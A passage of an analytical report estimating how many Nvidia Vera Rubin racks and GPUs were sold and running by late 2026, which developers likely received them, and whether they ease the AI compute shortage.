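| Power per rack | 180 kilowatts | 220 kilowatts |
| Total rack power | 400 megawatts | 630 megawatts |

Morgan Stanley's price and 200 kilowatts per rack give about 2,560 racks, 185,000 GPUs and 510 megawatts. The table uses SemiAnalysis's range for rack power. Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, an investment firm's guide, puts racks of this class at around 250 kilowatts, which would raise the high result to about 710 megawatts.

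The revenue covers the whole Rubin platform, so some of it may come from network switches, standalone CPUs or smaller servers. Every billion dollars of this equipment lowers the count by 110 to 140 racks. The smaller servers affect the GPU count less, because they contain Rubin GPUs too.

A second error works in the opposite direction. Customers also pay for storage drives, power supplies, cooling and the server maker's profit, but Nvidia's revenue includes only what Nvidia sells. According to Morgan Stanley, Nvidia charges $55,000 for each Rubin GPU and $5,000 for each Vera CPU, or $4.1 million per rack. If Nvidia earned nothing else from a rack, $20 billion would correspond to about 4,800 racks and 350,000 GPUs. Nvidia also sells the switch chips and network cards, so the real number of GPUs should be well below 350,000. But this error is probably the larger of the two, so the real number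 is more likely to be above the table's range than below it.

### Probably fewer than half were running in October

Some of the racks Nvidia had sold by late October were probably still in transit or being installed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, examines installation times in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In May 2025, CoreWeave disclosed a delay of about three months between delivery and first income, which it had cut to weeks by the end of that year. For Vera Rubin, Kerravala reported that hyperscalers needed about a month.

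The number of GPUs running by late October depended heavily on how long racks took to enter service after shipping. If weekly shipments grew steadily from zero over the 12 weeks or so after production shipments began, and each rack took four weeks to enter service, only racks shipped in the first eight weeks would have been running by then. Those racks would hold 44% of the GPUs shipped (8/12 squared), or 70,000 to 90,000. With a delay of three months, almost none would have been running.

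### Compared with the world's AI computing power

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power in H100 equivalents. It compares each chip's peak speed in dense 8-bit arithmetic with that of the H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A Rubin GPU reaches 35 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic and about half that in 8-bit. The H100 reaches about two petaflops in 8-bit, so one Rubin GPU counts as nearly nine H100s. The GPUs in the table above therefore provide between 1.4 and 1.8 million H100 equivalents.

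Epoch AI estimated that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million were in operation if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two.

That total was out of date by October 2026, but other figures can be used to extend it. Voronoi's *Ranked* lists 2.96 million H100 equivalents from Nvidia in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the sales it counted, so the total for that quarter was about 4.5 million. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, found that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. At that rate, companies would have sold another 22 million in the first nine months of 2026, including 9 million from July to September.

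By this estimate, the world total had reached about 42 million by the end of September, with about 33 million in operation if installation took three months. Vera Rubin's 1.4 to 1.8 million is 3 to 4% of the 42 million and 16 to 20% of one quarter's sales, a large share for a product in its first months.

In Vera Rubin's first quarter of volume sales, Nvidia sold about as much computing power as OpenAI had been using nine months earlier, at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at that time, in data centers with a total capacity of 1.9 gigawatts.

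The new racks would also need much less electricity, 0.6 to 0.9 gigawatts, or a third to a half of OpenAI's capacity. This estimate uses Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a whole site draws about twice as much power as its AI chips. The rule may overstate the need, since many Vera Rubin sites can do without chillers.

Epoch AI calls its measure an imperfect proxy because it relies on rated speeds. Rubin reads its memory only about six times as fast as the H100, which reads at 3.35 TB/s. Counting a Rubin GPU as nine H100s therefore overstates its performance on work limited by memory speed.

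### Which developers got the racks

The five largest cloud providers and other internet companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent what they need from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and that developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have.

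The table separates Vera Rubin hardware that was running from orders, deliveries and plans.

| Developer | Running | Ordered or arriving | Stated plans | Main source of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Workloads on a rack at Nvidia's test site in July | Systems shipping by July | Use "at scale" in the third quarter | Rented from cloud providers |
| Anthropic | Unclear | Vera CPUs delivered in May | Adoption of the Vera CPU | Rented from cloud providers |
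| Meta | Unclear | Systems shipping by July | Deployment by 2027 | Its own data centers, plus rented capacity |
| Microsoft | Test rack since March, production systems since August | Quantity unclear | Expansion of its European AI infrastructure | Its own data centers |
| Mistral | Unclear | Agreement that includes thousands of GPUs | Next generation of its Mistral Compute service | Its own capacity and a partnership with Microsoft |
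| SpaceX | Racks due online soon as of mid-November | Vera CPUs delivered in May | Expansion of its Colossus 2 data center | Its own data centers |

In June, Huang told shareholders that every major model developer and cloud provider was preparing to build on Vera Rubin, according to 郑. He was describing their plans, and production shipments had not yet begun.

OpenAI has the clearest link to the new racks. The Next Web reported that OpenAI planned to use them at large scale in the third quarter, but did not give a quantity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes OpenAI as relying mainly on Nvidia chips under long contracts, and assumes that the chips it adds each year match the mix Nvidia sells, after a delay. If this also held for Vera Rubin's first quarter, the system would account for nearly a fifth of the spending on OpenAI's new Nvidia hardware, though OpenAI's plan suggests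 a larger share.

Most of the growth in OpenAI's computing capacity in 2026 must have come from older hardware. Some outside forecasts put its capacity at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, at least 3 gigawatts more than at the start. Even if OpenAI had received every Vera Rubin rack sold by late October, those racks would have supplied less than a third of that increase.

Anthropic depends less on Nvidia. In April it signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of computing capacity, and Amazon aimed to bring one gigawatt of its own Trainium chips online for Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic also agreed to rent SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which predates Vera Rubin. Anthropic could get the new racks through CoreWeave, which it added as a provider in April, or through one of its larger cloud partners.

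Together, the two companies probably used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. The same share of the new racks would add roughly 210,000 to 360,000 H100 equivalents, or 8 to 13% of the roughly 2.7 million they had then. They may have received more, since frontier developers have a stronger reason than most customers to pay for the newest systems.

Mistral's agreement is small by comparison. NVIDIA announced in July that Mistral would use "thousands" of Vera Rubin GPUs to expand its capacity. A thousand GPUs fill about 14 racks and draw about 2.8 megawatts. The announcement's larger figure, "tens of thousands" of GPUs, covers Mistral's next-generation service and Microsoft's European infrastructure combined.

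US export controls largely kept Chinese companies from buying the racks, and Nvidia assumes no such sales in its forecast, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Renting abroad also became harder on 19 November, when the United States began requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

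### Amazon's 2 million GPUs and Google's 960,000

The largest Vera Rubin figures in the news are for future purchases or technical limits. The table converts them into racks on the assumption that every GPU is in an NVL72 and each rack uses 200 kilowatts.

| Announcement | GPUs | Equivalent racks | Rack power | Meaning of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2,000,000 | 27,800 | 5.6 gigawatts | Nvidia GPUs planned for 2027–2028, not all Vera Rubin NVL72 |
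| Google | 960,000 | 13,300 | 2.7 gigawatts | Apparently the most GPUs its network can join |
| Site in Japan | 27,500 | 380 | 76 megawatts | A planned site |

On 1 December, Buck described Amazon's plan for "2 million additional NVIDIA GPUs" across AWS in 2027 and 2028, about ten times the number of Rubin GPUs Nvidia had sold by late October. He did not say how many would be Rubin GPUs. The total probably spans several products and generations, because Amazon also sells smaller servers with Nvidia GPUs and Vera Rubin's successors are due in those years.

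The number for Google has caused more confusion. DoNews' *谷歌云宣布扩展英伟达Rubin平台，最多部署96万个GPU*, a Chinese news item from 22 October, gives a figure of up to 960,000 GPUs in its headline. Its text says both that Google's A5X instance went live on 21 October and that it would launch in November. A disclaimer at the end says an AI model generated the article.

In July Nvidia had explained that the 960,000 figure describes what Google's network allows, which is clusters of "tens of thousands" of Rubin GPUs at one site and "nearly a million" across several sites. Actually deploying 960,000 GPUs would have required more than four times as many as Nvidia had probably sold to all its customers by then. At Morgan Stanley's price, the racks alone would have cost about $104 billion.

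The Japanese site is smaller. If all its GPUs were in NVL72 racks, it would need about a seventh as many racks as Nvidia sold in the first quarter of volume sales.

### What can hold up a rack after delivery

A data center that replaces its GB300 racks with Vera Rubin racks can run fewer of them on the same power. With 100 megawatts for its racks, it can run about 770 GB300 racks at 130 kilowatts each, but only 500 Vera Rubin racks at 200 kilowatts each. About a third of the rack positions would stay empty, and the number of GPUs would fall from about 55,000 to 36,000. The data center's 4-bit computing power would still rise by about half, because each new GPU is 2.3 times as fast. The operator may also need larger pumps and stronger power connections for each rack.

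New buildings avoid these compromises but take years to plan and connect to the grid. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* uses Epoch AI's data to show 96 of the world's largest AI sites. In November 2026, 76 of them were operating and 20 were under construction. The website also lists eight projects that residents or courts had contested, blocked or stopped.

The same page cites a Gallup survey from March in which 71% of US adults opposed AI data centers in their area. It also cites a US government report projecting that data centers will use 6.7 to 12% of the country's electricity by 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023.

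These limits probably had little effect on the number of racks sold in the first quarter. Nvidia sold all it could make and served customers with finished sites first, so a shortage of power mostly affected which customers had to wait. Power will matter more as production grows. Nvidia estimates $40 billion in revenue per gigawatt, so once Vera Rubin's quarterly revenue reaches that amount, customers will need another gigawatt of data center capacity every three months.

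Once a rack is running, inference benefits first, because the rack can run an existing model as soon as the software is ready. Developers can also start additional training of an existing model early. Cognition, for example, was doing reinforcement learning on CoreWeave's racks in September.

Training a new model from scratch takes much longer. The developer first needs enough racks in one cluster, and some of the first production systems only reached data centers in August. Nvidia assumes a month for the main training run in its training example, and many runs take longer. The developer then has to refine the model, test it and prepare it for release. A frontier model trained mainly on Vera Rubin was therefore unlikely to appear before early 2027, and little of the training for models released in the fall of 2026 was done on it.

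### Do more efficient racks ease the shortage?

Analysts disagree about whether racks like Vera Rubin will relieve the shortage of computing power or whether growing demand will use up the added capacity.

The shortage of computing power may ease because a limited supply of chips and electricity now produces much more. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The remaining gain of about 1.8-fold comes from chips that do more useful work than their arithmetic speed suggests. Vera Rubin arrived too late to have contributed much to this growth, but it should continue the trend. At ordinary response speeds, an operator that cannot get more electricity could serve about twice as many users with Vera Rubin racks as with GB300 racks.

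However, Sevilla compared trends in inference capacity and use in *Is a compute crunch coming?* and found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. One reason is the move from chatbots to agents, which Nvidia says can use up to 15 times as many tokens as earlier AI applications. If customers gave their chatbot work to such agents, even a tenfold gain in tokens per megawatt would not offset the increase.

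Spending by the leading developers also supports this view. Anthropic's computing costs reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put them at nearly $10 billion in the third. By Epoch AI's account, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, so it has been able to pay for the additional capacity so far.

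Rental prices are the best available test for a surplus of computing power, which should make GPUs cheaper to rent. In May Epoch AI reported that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes. Kress said in November that prices were still rising, even for older GPUs.

Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 shows how much a developer will pay for older hardware. It agreed to spend up to $15 billion a year on the site's roughly 300,000 H100 equivalents and part of Colossus 2. If all of that money went to Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per H100 equivalent per hour. The real price is lower because the deal also covers part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

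Demand has so far absorbed the added computing power. New computing capacity was doubling every nine months while rental prices rose. But this is weak evidence of Vera Rubin's own effect, because it made up only a few percent of the world's capacity when Kress spoke, and prices might have risen more without it.

How severe the shortage is for frontier developers also depends on how much capacity they can take from other users. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore grow faster than the supply of chips for a few years by outbidding others. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, their combined share will double in about two and a half years. Other companies could face a shortage during that time even if the leading developers get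 most of what they want.

Demand can't keep growing at its early 2026 pace for long. Tripling every quarter, as Anthropic's revenue nearly did, would mean an 80-fold increase in a year. If growth slows while Nvidia ships Vera Rubin in large numbers, rental prices should fall first for older GPUs, which cost their operators more per token.
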